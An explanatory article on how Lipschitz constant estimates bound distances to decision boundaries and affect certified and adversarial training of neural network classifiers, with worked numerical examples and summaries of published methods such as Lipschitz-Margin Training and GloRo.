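# How Lipschitz Constant Estimates Affect Adversarial Training and Decision Boundaries

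## How does a Lipschitz constant bound the distance to a decision boundary?

The Lipschitz constant of a function is the largest ratio between a change in its output and the change in input that produced it. For a neural network that classifies inputs, the constant limits how fast the network's scores can change as the input changes, and therefore how small a change in the input can alter the predicted class. The constant is named after Rudolf Lipschitz, a German mathematician who wrote down an early form of the condition in 1864, according to *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial on networks with a known Lipschitz constant.

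In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) searched for the smallest pixel changes that would make a network change its label for an image it had classified correctly. They found such changes for every image they tried on every network they studied, and they named the altered images adversarial examples. On AlexNet, an image classifier, the changes in 64 examples averaged about 0.0065 on a pixel scale from 0 to 1, too little for a person to notice.

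Adversarial training searches for harmful changes to the input while the network is learning, and trains the network on the ones it finds. Lipschitz-based methods instead use the Lipschitz constant to prove that no harmful change exists within some distance of the original input. They usually use an estimate of the constant because the exact value is hard to compute.

### Scores, boundaries and two kinds of margin

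A classifier of this sort computes a score, called a logit, for each class and predicts the class with the highest logit. The decision boundary is the set of inputs at which two classes tie for the highest logit.

Researchers in this field usually measure distance to the boundary with the ℓ2 norm, which is ordinary straight-line length. It is the square root of the sum of the squared changes in each coordinate, so changing ten pixels by 0.1 each gives an ℓ2 length of about 0.32. The ℓ∞ norm, also common, is the largest change in any single coordinate, which is 0.1 in this example. The perturbation radius, ε, is the largest change that researchers train or test the model against.

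Given a norm, *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan, 2026) defines a function f as Lipschitz with constant L if ‖f(u) − f(v)‖ ≤ L·‖u − v‖ for every pair of inputs u and v. Any larger number also satisfies the inequality, so "the" Lipschitz constant means the smallest one that does. The constant is global if the inequality covers all inputs, and local if it covers only inputs in a neighbourhood of one point. A local constant can be much smaller than the global one. For a smooth function with a single output, the constant is the steepest slope anywhere in the region, which is the largest length of the gradient.

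The word "margin" has two meanings. The logit margin is the score of the correct class minus the highest score of any other class. The input margin is the distance from the input to the nearest point on the decision boundary. Only the input margin measures robustness, and a large logit margin does not by itself imply a large input margin.

A larger logit margin does not imply a more distant decision boundary. Suppose the input is a single number x, there are two classes, and the logit margin is 100x for a steep classifier and 2x for a shallow one. Both switch class at x = 0. The steep classifier has a logit margin of 10 at x = 0.1, while the shallow one has a logit margin of only 2 at x = 1, ten times as far from the boundary. Similarly, multiplying any network's logits by 50 makes every logit margin 50 times as large without moving the boundary.

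Real networks show the same thing. Brau and colleagues plotted the logit margin around one image from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs. In a conventional network, ResNet-56, the margin fell from 10.2 at the image to zero within a distance of about 0.07, an average drop of roughly 146 per unit of distance. A network constrained to a Lipschitz constant of 1 was guaranteed to have no decision boundary within about 0.24 of the same image. By the formula derived below, that distance corresponds to a logit margin of only about 0.34.

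The standard cross-entropy loss rewards a large logit margin. *Certified Robustness via Dynamic Margin Maximization and Improved Lipschitz Regularization* (Fazlyab, Entesari and colleagues, 2023) points out that increasing this margin does not necessarily increase the input margin, which is the distance from an input to the decision boundary, if the logits vary rapidly near the boundary.

### From a logit margin to a guaranteed distance

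Let g be the predicted class's logit minus the logit of one rival class. At the input x, g has a positive value m. If g has Lipschitz constant L, then any change δ to the input satisfies |g(x + δ) − g(x)| ≤ L·‖δ‖, so g(x + δ) is at least m − L·‖δ‖. This lower bound is positive when ‖δ‖ < m/L, so no change smaller than m/L can reverse the order of the two logits.

*Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Weng, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) illustrates the argument with a graph of g. Two straight lines with slopes L and −L pass through the graph's point at x, and the graph must stay inside the double cone between them. The falling line reaches zero at a distance m/L from x, so g cannot reach zero at any smaller distance.

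With more than two classes, one repeats the calculation for each competing class and keeps the smallest result, which does not always come from the class with the second-highest score. If that class trails by 2 with a Lipschitz constant of 1, its boundary is at least 2 away, while the boundary with a class that trails by 3 with a constant of 6 may be only 0.5 away.

To avoid tracking a separate constant for every pair of classes, many methods use one Lipschitz constant, L, for the whole vector of logits. For a correctly classified input with logit margin m, the guaranteed distance, or certified radius, is then m/(√2·L). *Lipschitz-Margin Training* (Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama, 2018) proves this bound. In the proof, the √2 arises because a change δ in the input can lower the top logit by some amount a while raising a rival by some amount b, which reduces the margin by a + b. The logit vector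 can move by an ℓ2 length of at most L·‖δ‖, so a² + b² ≤ (L·‖δ‖)². If L·‖δ‖ = 1, moving only one logit reduces the margin by at most 1. Moving both by about 0.707 reduces it by about 1.414, or √2, which is the maximum.

*Efficient and Accurate Estimation of Lipschitz Constants for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) gives an equivalent geometric interpretation, in which the Euclidean distance in logit space from the current vector to the nearest tie is the logit gap divided by √2. Under the ℓ∞ norm, the distance is the gap divided by 2, because both logits can move by the full amount at once.

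Removing or even reducing the √2 requires knowing more about the network than its Lipschitz constant L. *Rethinking Lipschitz Neural Networks and Certified Robustness* (2022) contains a matching worst case, a function with constant L for which an input change of exactly the certified size lowers the top logit by m/2 and raises a rival by m/2, producing a tie.

Suppose a network has L = 5 and, for some image, the correct class scores 4.0 while the other two classes score 1.5 and 0.5. The logit margin is 2.5, so the certified radius is 2.5/(1.414 × 5), or about 0.35. The image is certified at ε = 0.25, which requires a margin of only 1.77. Certification at ε = 0.5 would require a margin of 3.54, so the image may or may not be robust at that distance. Now suppose the pairwise constants are also known, and are 5 for the top class against the runner-up and 6 for the top class against the last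 class. Dividing each margin by its constant gives 0.5 and 0.58. The certified radius is the smaller of these, so it rises from 0.35 to 0.5 without any change to the network.

### When the certificate equals the true distance, and when it falls short

The certified radius is a lower bound on the input margin. For it to be exact, the logit difference must fall at the full rate L along the whole straight path from the input to the nearest boundary point. (The √2 form needs, in addition, that the two logits share the movement equally.)

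The bound is exact for linear classifiers when it uses a separate Lipschitz constant for each pair of classes, because the difference between two class scores has the same slope everywhere. *Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation* (Hein and Andriushchenko, 2017) notes that its bound is exact in this case. The bound is also exact for a two-class score that equals the signed distance to the boundary, positive on one side and negative on the other. The gradient of this score has length 1 almost everywhere, so its Lipschitz constant is 1 and the bound equals the distance.

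The bound can be much smaller than the true distance when the score is steep in one place and flat in another. Suppose the logit margin is 100x up to x = 0.1 and stays at 10 from there on. The input x = 1 is 1 unit from the boundary at x = 0, but its certificate is only 10/100 = 0.1. The steep stretch near the boundary makes the global Lipschitz constant 100, and the bound uses that constant for every input.

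A local constant makes the bound much tighter here. It holds only inside its own neighbourhood, so the guaranteed distance is the smaller of the neighbourhood's radius R and the margin divided by the local constant. The score does not change within a distance of 0.9 from x = 1, so the local constant there is zero. The best choice of R therefore gives a guarantee of 0.9, against a true distance of 1. The √2 form also works locally, with a constant taken over the ε-neighbourhood of the input, as in *Analytical bounds on the local Lipschitz constants of ReLU networks* (2021).

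Hein and Andriushchenko thought a robust classifier would naturally be roughly constant over large regions and change sharply between classes, so they argued for using local Lipschitz constants. In their experiments, the local bounds were up to 8 times smaller than the global ones.

Leino (2023), in *Limitations of Piecewise Linearity for Efficient Robustness Certification*, weakens that argument considerably. The flat-and-steep score and the plain score x have the same boundary, at zero, but the global certificate is exact for the plain score. Leino proves more generally that, for any boundary a Lipschitz function can produce, some Lipschitz function has that boundary and a global certificate that certifies exactly the inputs robust at ε. A weak global certificate can therefore be fixed by changing the score without moving the boundary. This is the argument for including the certificate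 in the training loss, so that the network learns a score for which the certificate is strong.

The proof requires scores that can curve, but most networks in this literature are piecewise linear, so their decision boundaries are made of flat facets. Where the facets meet at a corner, the points at distance ε from the boundary form a rounded surface. The edge of the certified region instead runs parallel to the facets, even if L is exact, unless the network spends extra capacity on approximating the curve. In Leino's thought experiment, d perpendicular facets meet at a corner, and the certificate rejects every point in a cube of width ε opposite it. Some of those points are as far as √d·ε from the boundary. By Leino's formula, the share of the cube within ε of the boundary is 79% in two dimensions and about 0.25% in ten. The example is idealised and does not measure how often trained networks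 have such corners near real data.

Tsuzuku and colleagues compared the certified distance, which is the margin divided by the local constant, with the smallest adversarial change the DeepFool attack found. For a small convolutional network with ordinary training, DeepFool's distance was about 1.8 times the certified distance. After training with the certificate in the loss, the ratio was 1.15. Both ratios are rough because the constants came from the largest gradients found by search, and DeepFool may miss the nearest boundary point. Still, the drop is consistent with the idea that training can make a score more suitable for certification.

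### Adversarial training and the bracket on robust accuracy

Adversarial training involves no Lipschitz constant. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write it as a min-max problem. With θ for the network's parameters and y for the correct label of x, the aim is to find

min over θ of the average, over examples (x, y), of [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of loss(θ, x + δ, y) ].

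The inner maximum is the highest loss that any allowed change to the input can cause. The outer minimum is ordinary training on these worst-case inputs instead of the clean ones.

Nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for a network of useful size, so adversarial training uses an attack to approximate it. The standard attack is projected gradient descent (PGD). It starts at a random point in the allowed region, takes a step in a direction that increases the loss, moves back to the nearest allowed point if the step has left the region, and repeats. Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starts on each of several images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. They took this as evidence that other gradient-based attacks would not do much better, but granted that isolated, higher maxima could exist.

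The change an attack finds produces a loss no higher than the true maximum. Adversarial training therefore minimises a lower bound on the worst-case loss, and reducing that bound does not necessarily reduce the worst-case loss itself. The resulting network may be very robust, but the training does not prove that it is.

The same asymmetry appears when one tests a finished model. The aim is to measure true robust accuracy, the share of test inputs that the model classifies correctly both unchanged and under every change of size at most ε. *Is Certifying $\ell_p$ Robustness Still Worthwhile?* (Mangal, Leino and colleagues, 2023) explains that deciding this exactly is NP-complete for standard networks. In practice, people therefore report two substitutes.

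Attack accuracy is the share of inputs still classified correctly after a particular attack. A truly robust input survives every attack, but a vulnerable one also survives if the attack misses the harmful change. Attack accuracy is therefore never below the true figure. Certified accuracy is the share of inputs with both a correct prediction and a certified radius of at least ε. (Both conditions are needed, because a certificate shows only that a prediction is stable, and a wrong prediction can be perfectly stable.) Each of these inputs is truly robust, but some robust inputs lack a large enough certificate. Hence

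certified accuracy ≤ true robust accuracy ≤ attack accuracy.

If 600 of 1,000 test images have certificates and 700 survive the attack, true robust accuracy on that test set lies between 60% and 70%. The 100 images that survive without a certificate may or may not be robust. A stronger attack can lower the upper bound, as *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent* (2025) notes, and a tighter certificate can raise the lower bound. The size of the gap does not show whether the attack is too weak or the certificate too loose. A certified accuracy of 60% for one model and an accuracy under attack of 70% for another also do not establish which model is more robust.

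The upper end of the bracket holds for any attack, however poor, but the lower end holds only if the certificate is sound, meaning that it never certifies an input that is not robust. A Lipschitz certificate is sound only if the constant in the denominator is no smaller than the exact one and the computer's arithmetic does not round the radius upward. *Getting a-Round Guarantees* (2022) describes attacks on linear models that exploit rounding errors of around 10⁻¹⁵ to find adversarial examples inside the computed radius. An estimate that is too small does more damage, since using half the true constant doubles every radius.

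## How does an estimate enter training, and what does an error in it change?

Ordinary adversarial training, as Mądry and colleagues formulated it, uses no estimate of the Lipschitz constant L, so an error in such an estimate cannot move the network's decision boundary. Designers add an estimate, K, when they want the network to have large certified radii, because the certified radius has K in its denominator. The estimate can enter through a margin requirement in the loss, a penalty on the constant, or layers built to a fixed constant.

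### Three routes into training

A margin requirement puts K directly into the loss. A certificate at radius ε needs a logit margin m above √2·ε·K, so the simplest loss of this kind is max(0, √2·ε·K − m). This hinge loss, which Brau and colleagues list among the standard choices, is zero once an input is certified and otherwise equals the shortfall in margin. Fazlyab and colleagues instead divide margins by the estimates for each pair of classes to compute a certified radius, and penalise correctly classified inputs for which this radius is small. Doubling every estimate halves every radius, so inputs seem closer to the boundary than they are. Fazlyab and colleagues therefore want an accurate bound, to prevent excessive regularisation and let training move the boundary more directly.

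A penalty method adds a term that grows with K to the ordinary loss and relies on the ordinary loss to produce the margin. In *Training robust neural networks using Lipschitz bounds*, Pauli, Koch and colleagues (2020) minimise the loss plus μK², where μ is a weight that the designer chooses. In *The multiplicative Lipschitz bound as an inductive bias*, Kuang, Xu and colleagues (2026) minimise the loss plus μK, where K is the product of the layers' constants. They periodically multiply μ by K divided by the target constant, so μ rises while K is above the target and falls while K is below it.

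*Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* (2026) compares pairs of points and penalises a pair if the network's outputs are further apart than the target constant times the distance between the inputs. If the penalty reaches zero, those pairs satisfy the target, but other pairs may still violate it. The largest ratio of output distance to input distance in any sample of pairs is at most the exact Lipschitz constant, so this penalty acts on a lower bound, whereas Pauli and Kuang use upper bounds.

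If layers are built to have a fixed constant, K is known before training starts. One way to do this is to divide a layer's weight matrix by its largest singular value, which is the most that the matrix can stretch any vector. The layer then has a constant of 1, and a stack of such layers has a product bound of 1. Other designs use matrices that preserve length, either constructing them from free parameters or restricting the optimiser to such matrices. Pauli and colleagues also have a version that enforces a chosen bound throughout training, and they note that lowering the bound generally worsens the fit.

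Training must still require a margin when the Lipschitz constant is fixed. Brau and colleagues point out that a network with a constant of 1, trained without regard to the margin, can have certificates that are correct but close to zero.

### Lipschitz-Margin Training, step by step

Lipschitz-Margin Training, the method of Tsuzuku and colleagues, changes an ordinary training step in one place. The network computes its logits for an image, and a separate routine computes the Lipschitz estimate K from the weights. The method then adds √2·ε·K to every logit except the correct one. Softmax turns the altered logits into probabilities, and the cross-entropy loss is minus the logarithm of the correct class's probability.

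After the addition, the correct class still has the highest logit only if its original margin was above √2·ε·K, which is the condition for a certificate at ε. Training the network to classify correctly with the addition therefore trains it to meet that condition.

The three-class image from the previous section has logits of 4.0, 1.5 and 0.5, with a constant of 5. Without the addition, the correct class has a probability of 0.90 and the loss is 0.11. At ε = 0.25, the method adds 1.77 to the two wrong logits, which become 3.27 and 2.27. The correct class still has the highest logit, but its probability falls to 0.60 and the loss rises to 0.51. At ε = 0.5, the method adds 3.54, which raises the runner-up's logit to 5.04, above the correct class's 4.0, and the loss to 1.58.

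Gradient descent can lower this loss by widening the margin or by reducing K, since K is a differentiable function of the weights. Multiplying all the logits by 50 would not certify an uncertified image, because it multiplies both the margin and K by 50.

Tsuzuku and colleagues compute K by multiplying the constants of successive layers and adding the constants of branches whose outputs the network sums. They estimate each linear layer's constant by power iteration, which applies the layer repeatedly to a vector until the vector lines up with the direction the layer stretches most. One iteration per training step is enough in practice and takes about as much computation as adding one image to the batch.

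Tsuzuku and colleagues made training more stable with two adjustments. They started with a small ε and raised it to its full value over the first five passes through the data. They also capped the addition at the correct class's current lead, so the altered runner-up could at most tie with it, and added nothing when the network misclassified the image.

### GloRo and the "cannot certify" class

Leino, Wang and Fredrikson (2021), in *Globally-Robust Neural Networks*, leave the original logits alone and add one more. Their GloRo networks have an extra class, written ⊥, which stands for "cannot certify". Let j be the class with the highest logit, and let K_ij be an upper bound on the Lipschitz constant of the difference between logits j and i. The logit of ⊥ is

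max over i ≠ j of [ logit_i + ε·K_ij ].

Within a distance ε of the input, class i can gain at most ε·K_ij on class j. If class j still has a higher logit than ⊥, no other class can overtake it within ε, so the prediction is certified. A simpler version replaces K_ij with the sum of separate bounds for the two logits, which assumes that one falls and the other rises as much as its bound allows.

For the same image, with pairwise constants of 5 and 6, a radius of 0.25 raises the two rival scores to 2.75 and 2.0. The logit of ⊥ is the larger of these, 2.75, which is below the top score of 4.0. At a radius of 0.6, the rival scores are 4.5 and 4.1, so the logit of ⊥ exceeds the top score and the image has no certificate.

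Training can then use ordinary cross-entropy over the enlarged set of classes, where ⊥ is never the correct label. Leino and colleagues contrast this with Lipschitz-Margin Training, which adds the same amount to the logit of every wrong class. In GloRo, only the class closest to overtaking the predicted one determines the ⊥ logit, so the loss does not penalise a distant class just for being wrong. The methods also treat misclassified inputs differently, since GloRo measures the margin from the predicted class and Lipschitz-Margin Training measures it from the correct one.

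Leino and colleagues got better certified accuracy from a loss modelled on TRADES, a form of adversarial training that weighs correct predictions against stable ones:

loss = CE(f(x), y) + λ·KL( f̄(x) ‖ f(x) ).

Here f is the original network, f̄ is the network with the extra class, CE is cross-entropy, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. The CE term rewards accuracy and does not involve K. The KL term involves K but not the label y, so it treats the predicted class as if it were correct. The weight λ sets the balance between the two terms, and Leino and colleagues often raised it during training, for instance from 0 to 2 over 500 passes through MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. The GloRo version overestimates the robust error because it relies on an upper bound, while the attacks used in TRADES underestimate it.

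Later losses refine the same idea. According to Brau and colleagues, the amount EMMA adds depends on which rival class is currently closest, and BRONet's loss puts less weight on inputs whose margins are already large. Other losses divide the logits by a temperature, which *LiST* (2026) treats as a rescaling of L.

### A constant error is a change of radius

Let K = cL, so that c is above 1 for an overestimate and below 1 for an underestimate. Suppose for now that c is the same whatever the network's weights are. The margin requirement is then

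m > √2·ε·K = √2·ε·(c·L) = √2·(cε)·L.

An estimate c times the exact constant imposes the same requirement at radius ε as the exact constant does at radius cε. In the hinge loss, in Lipschitz-Margin Training and in GloRo, K appears only multiplied by ε, so the loss is the same function of the weights in both cases. Training therefore produces the same network, given the same starting point and order of examples. At ε = 0.5, an estimate twice the exact constant has the same effect as the exact constant at ε = 1, and an estimate half the exact constant has the same effect as the exact constant at ε = 0.25.

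If K overestimates the exact constant L by a fixed factor c, the network is trained for a radius larger than ε. Certifying it with the same K, however, gives radii of m/(√2·c·L), which are 1/c times those the exact constant would give.

An error of a constant factor c would be easy to correct. The designer could divide the training radius by c or, without knowing c, try several radii and keep the best. Some overestimation may even help. Leino and colleagues trained two of their MNIST networks at a radius of 0.45 and tested them at 0.3, which has the same effect on training as a 50% overestimate. They trained some of their CIFAR-10 networks at 0.155 and tested them at 0.141, a difference of 10%.

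An experiment by Tsuzuku and colleagues suggests that the effective radius can be much larger than the nominal one. They trained a 16-layer network on photographs of house numbers with ε = 0.01. Its accuracy was 55% against an attack of size 0.5, compared with 21% for the same architecture trained with ordinary weight decay. Its clean accuracy was 96.4%, compared with 98.3%. A true training radius of 0.01 would hardly explain a benefit at 50 times that distance. The certified radius was above 0.029 for only a little more than half of the test images, although more than half survived the attack at 0.5. Both results would be expected if K was many times larger than L, but they do not prove it, because the attack may have missed some adversarial examples and certificates can be small for other reasons.

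On the other two routes, an estimate K that is always c times the exact constant L changes a different setting. A penalty of μK² equals c²μL², so the error has the same effect as changing the penalty weight from μ to c²μ. If the designer holds K at or below a target, L has to stay at or below the target divided by c, so an overestimate makes the network flatter than the designer intended.

### A boundary between four points

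A one-dimensional example shows where training places the boundary. An input x has the score x − b and is classified as positive if that score is positive. The boundary is at b, and the slope is fixed at 1, so L = 1. There are three negative training points at 0 and one positive point at 1.6. A point's margin is its distance from the boundary, negated if the point is on the wrong side. With a single score there is no √2, so the loss for each point is max(0, cε − margin), with radius ε = 0.5.

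| c | Required margin, cε | Best b | Distance from the negative points | Distance from the positive point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.2 | anywhere from 0.2 to 1.4 | 0.2 to 1.4 | 0.2 to 1.4 |
| 1 | 0.5 | anywhere from 0.5 to 1.1 | 0.5 to 1.1 | 0.5 to 1.1 |
| 2 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| 4 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 0.4, on the wrong side |

With c = 0.4, the loss is zero even if the boundary lies 0.2 from a training point, so training can end with a point that is not robust at 0.5. Training can also avoid this outcome, because b = 0.8, halfway between the classes, has zero loss too. With the exact constant, every boundary with zero loss leaves all four points robust at 0.5.

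With c = 2, each point needs a margin of 1.0, but the classes are only 1.6 apart, so no boundary gives both classes their full margin. Moving the boundary to the right reduces the loss of three points and increases the loss of one, so the total loss falls until the negative points have their full margin, at b = 1.0. The positive point is then 0.6 from the boundary. All four points are still robust at 0.5, but the positive point's certificate, computed with K = 2, is only 0.3.

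With c = 4, the same calculation puts the boundary at 2.0, beyond the positive point. The network classifies everything between 0 and 1.6 as negative, and clean accuracy on the four points falls from 100% to 75%.

Up to c = 1.6, some boundary meets the margin requirement at every point. Above that, the best boundary is at 0.5c. The positive point is no longer robust at radius 0.5 once c passes 2.2, and it is misclassified once c passes 3.2. The boundary shifts toward the positive point because there are three negative points and only one positive point. With one negative point instead of three, every b from 0.6 to 1.0 would have the same loss at c = 2.

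### From four points to a deep network

The threshold at c = 1.6 generalizes to other networks. Leino and colleagues prove that if a classifier is robust at radius ε around two points and assigns them different classes, the points must be more than 2ε apart. Training with K = cL requires robustness at cε, so two points of different classes must be more than 2cε apart. A constant overestimate can therefore still allow a good boundary if the classes are that far apart. If they are closer, some points must have a smaller margin than required, and the loss determines which. The effect of an underestimate also generalizes. Meeting a requirement that is too weak does not guarantee robustness at ε, and other influences on training determine how close the boundary comes to the points.

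Some details do not carry over to deep networks or to cross-entropy loss. A deep network can bend its boundary, so a conflict in one region need not shift the boundary everywhere. Cross-entropy loss keeps decreasing as the margin grows, even after the margin requirement is met, so there is no range of boundaries with exactly equal loss.

The example's fixed slope also matters. If training could change it, the hinge loss would be useless, because a slope of zero makes K, every margin and the loss zero. A slope of zero does not make cross-entropy zero, but it can still be the best solution. With a free slope and the two-class form of cross-entropy, the best solution for the four points at any c above 1.6 is a constant score that gives the negative class a probability of three quarters. Tsuzuku and colleagues point out more generally that constant functions become optimal if the required radius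 is extremely large. A large enough constant overestimate has the same effect.

In a deep network, c depends on the weights, and this is the most important difference. Kuang and colleagues give an example with ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. The first unit computes ReLU(1000x), and the second multiplies that result by −1000 before applying ReLU. The second unit's input is never positive, so the output is always zero and the exact constant is 0, but the product bound is a million.

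The same function can have many values of c. If one divides the weights and bias going into a ReLU unit by a positive number and multiplies the outgoing weights by the same number, the network computes the same function, but the product bound can change. Kuang and colleagues prove that such rescaling can make the bound arbitrarily large for any ReLU network. They also used rescaling alone to reduce the bound for a small MNIST network from 26.78 to 21.94 in 31 seconds. The decision boundary did not move, but the margin required by Lipschitz-Margin Training would have fallen by 18%.

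If the estimate K is the true constant L multiplied by an error factor c, its gradient is c·∇L + L·∇c. When c is constant, the second term is zero, and training can reduce K only by making the function less steep. When c varies with the weights, gradient descent can also reduce K by making the estimate more accurate. Kuang and colleagues analyse a stack of linear layers that must together compute the identity function, whose exact constant is 1. They prove that minimising the product bound under this constraint brings it to exactly 1. Real networks are not linear, so the proof covers only a toy case, but Kuang and colleagues argue that the same thing happens in networks with many more parameters than necessary.

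In measurements, too, bounds are tighter after training that uses them. Tsuzuku and colleagues compared K with the steepest slope they could find in a small convolutional network. K was 39.9 times as large after ordinary training and 1.42 times as large after Lipschitz-Margin Training, though the true ratios may be lower because a search can miss the steepest point. GloRo networks also end up with much tighter bounds than conventional ones. *Tight and Efficient Upper Bound on Spectral Norm of Convolutional Layers* (2024) reports that penalising an upper bound on a single layer's constant made that bound more precise. Ordinary training has no term that rewards a tighter bound. In *Some Fundamental Aspects about Lipschitz Continuity of Neural Networks* (2023), the upper and lower estimates both grew during ordinary training, and the upper one became extremely large for deeper models.

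The effective radius cε therefore changes as training proceeds. If c fell from 40 to 1.4, a nominal radius of 0.1 would act like a radius of 4 at the start and 0.14 at the end, so no single choice of ε cancels the error throughout training. This change may be part of why increasing ε gradually made Lipschitz-Margin Training more stable, although Tsuzuku and colleagues say only that strong regularisation early on can cause instability. With layers built to a constant of 1, K cannot fall. In that case c equals 1/L, and training can reduce it only by making the network steeper, up to a Lipschitz constant of 1.

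Training cannot always remove the error. The product bound ignores biases, which determine where along the input each unit is steep. Kuang and colleagues construct networks with one hidden layer in which changing only the biases raises the exact constant from zero to a value proportional to the number of units, without changing the product bound. The constant is large if all the units are steep in the same place and small if they are steep in different places or cancel out. A loss based on the product bound requires the same margin from all of these networks, even the flatter ones. It favours functions that the architecture can represent with a small product bound, so the resulting boundary may differ from the one that the exact constant would produce at any radius.

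## What happens when the constant is overestimated?

Most methods that use a Lipschitz estimate in training overestimate the constant, because a certificate is valid only with an upper bound and the exact constant is usually infeasible to compute.

### Why the usual estimate is too high

Scaman and Virmaux (2018), in *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks*, proved that computing the exact Lipschitz constant is NP-hard even for a ReLU network with two layers of weights. Unless P = NP, no algorithm can compute it for every such network in time polynomial in the network's size.

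A ReLU unit is on when its input is positive and off otherwise. For any fixed pattern of on and off units, the network is linear, and its Lipschitz constant is the largest singular value of one matrix. The network's exact Lipschitz constant is the largest of these values over all the patterns that inputs can produce. A hidden layer of 50 units has up to 2⁵⁰ patterns, about 10¹⁵. The hardness proof concerns the worst case, and small networks can be easier. Scaman and Virmaux could search a grid of inputs for the steepest point when the network had up to about five input coordinates.

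The product bound avoids the search. If one layer can stretch a change by at most 2 and the next by at most 3, the two together can stretch it by at most 6. Luo and colleagues give a short proof that this rule holds for any two functions. The product is exact only if the first layer maps the direction it stretches most onto the direction the next layer stretches most.

Suppose one layer multiplies its two inputs by 2 and 0.5, and the next multiplies them by 0.5 and 2. Each layer has a Lipschitz constant of 2, so the product bound is 4. But the second layer undoes the first, so the exact constant of the pair is 1. Adding a ReLU between the layers changes neither the bound nor the exact constant. A stack of five such pairs still has a constant of 1, but its product bound is 1,024.

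Scaman and Virmaux estimated the possible size of this error in an idealised network. They assumed that each weight matrix stretches one direction far more than any other, and that these directions are random and unrelated from layer to layer. The activation layer between two matrices can improve the alignment of their directions only by switching units on or off. Alignment is best when it keeps only the units where the two directions agree in sign, which in a wide layer passes on about 1/π of the stretch. The product bound is then too high by a factor of at least π for each activation layer, or about 100 for a network with five weight layers and four activation layers between them. Real weight matrices are neither random nor dominated by one direction, so this calculation explains how the error can grow with depth but does not predict its size in a trained network.

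Another cause of overestimation, besides misalignment, is that the product bound allows for ReLU units being on together even if they never are. For example, a network can compute |x| as ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), where one unit is always off when the other is on. The first layer turns x into the pair (x, −x), which has length √2·|x|, so the layer's constant is √2. The last layer adds the two results, and its constant is also √2. The product bound is therefore 2, but |x| never has a slope steeper than 1. No other weights for these two units compute |x| with a product below 2.

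### How the error reaches the decision boundary

The absolute value also shows how an overestimate can spoil training. Suppose class A has training points at −1 and 1, and class B has one at 0. The score |x| − 0.5 is positive for A and negative for B, and every point is 0.5 from its nearest boundary, at −0.5 or 0.5. The exact Lipschitz constant is 1, which gives each point a certificate of 0.5. The two-ReLU network computes the same score but has a product bound of 2, which halves each certificate to 0.25.

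If the network is trained to be robust at ε = 0.4, the loss requires a margin of ε times the estimated Lipschitz constant, which is 0.4 × 2 = 0.8. The factor of √2 does not apply because the network outputs a single score. All three points have a margin of 0.5, so the loss penalises them even though they are robust at 0.4.

To see where training ends, let the score be a|x| − b, where training chooses a and b, and let the loss be two-class cross-entropy after subtracting the required margin. The exact Lipschitz constant is a, so the required margin is 0.4a. Setting b = a/2 gives every point a margin of 0.5a, which is enough. Increasing a while keeping b = a/2 then brings the loss arbitrarily close to zero, with the boundary still at −0.5 and 0.5.

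With the product bound, 2a, the required margin is 0.8a. The A points have a margin of a − b and the B point has a margin of b. These margins add up to a, but the required margins add up to 1.6a, so at least one class always falls short, and the shortfall grows as the score gets steeper. The loss is lowest at a = 0, where the score is constant and gives class A a probability of two thirds. The network then labels every input A, and its clean accuracy on the three points falls from 100% to 67%.

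The same overestimate does no harm at ε = 0.2. The required margin is then 0.4a, and a boundary anywhere between 0.4 and 0.6 on each side satisfies it. The exact constant would allow anything between 0.2 and 0.8, so the overestimate only keeps the boundary nearer the middle of the gap. It starts to do harm at ε = 0.25, where the overestimated margin uses up all the room between the classes.

If the designer penalises or caps the estimated Lipschitz constant, an overestimate makes the weights smaller and the score flatter than intended. The margins used in the ordinary loss also shrink, and whether the boundary becomes smoother depends partly on how the designer scales the loss.

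In *Training Certifiably Robust Neural Networks with Efficient Local Lipschitz Bounds*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2021) attribute much of the low clean accuracy of certified training to loose global bounds, which regularise the network too strongly and reduce its capacity. They propose training with a tighter bound.

### Functions that a ReLU network cannot represent

Huster, Chiang and Chadha (2018) proved in *Limitations of the Lipschitz constant as a defense against adversarial examples* that no ReLU network, whatever its depth or width, can compute |x| with a product bound of 1 if the bound uses the ℓ∞ norm for each layer.

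In their proof, Huster and colleagues measure how much the slope of the score varies along a straight line through the input space. They add up all the changes in slope along the line, add the size of the slope at each end, and call the total the intrinsic variability of the slope. For |x|, the slope changes from −1 to 1, which adds 2, and each end adds 1, so the total is 4.

A single input coordinate has a constant slope of at most 1 along the line, so its total is at most 2. A linear layer can multiply the largest total by at most the layer's constant, and a ReLU cannot increase it. A network with product bound K therefore has a total of at most 2K. Since |x| has a total of 4, any network that computes it must have a product bound of at least 2.

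The required bound grows with the number of turns, even if the function never gets steeper. A zigzag with slopes of 1 and −1 and nine turns has a total of 20, so its product bound is at least 10. The sine function also has a constant of 1, but it never stops turning, so no finite bound is enough to approximate it everywhere. The same reasoning applies to classification. If 11 points lie one unit apart on a line with alternating labels, a good boundary is 0.5 from every point, but a ReLU network with this product bound cannot certify all of them beyond 0.05.

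Well-separated data are therefore not enough. Huster and colleagues report that 95% of CIFAR-10 images are at least 4.58 in ℓ2 distance from the nearest image of another class. Researchers often test at a radius of 36/255, about 0.141, so the classes are about 16 times further apart than robustness at that radius requires. An estimate that was always five times the exact constant would still leave plenty of room for a good boundary. But the factor by which the product bound overestimates the constant varies, and it is largest for functions that bend often. A boundary between natural images may need such a function.

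Huster and colleagues also trained a network with 500 hidden units on MNIST while penalising its product bound. A moderate penalty increased the share of images they could certify. Stronger penalties reduced clean accuracy and eventually stopped improving the certificates. The same happened on the training images, which suggests that the network was underfitting the data rather than memorising them. Extra layers helped only slightly under the ℓ2 norm, and under the ℓ∞ norm the deeper networks were hard to train.

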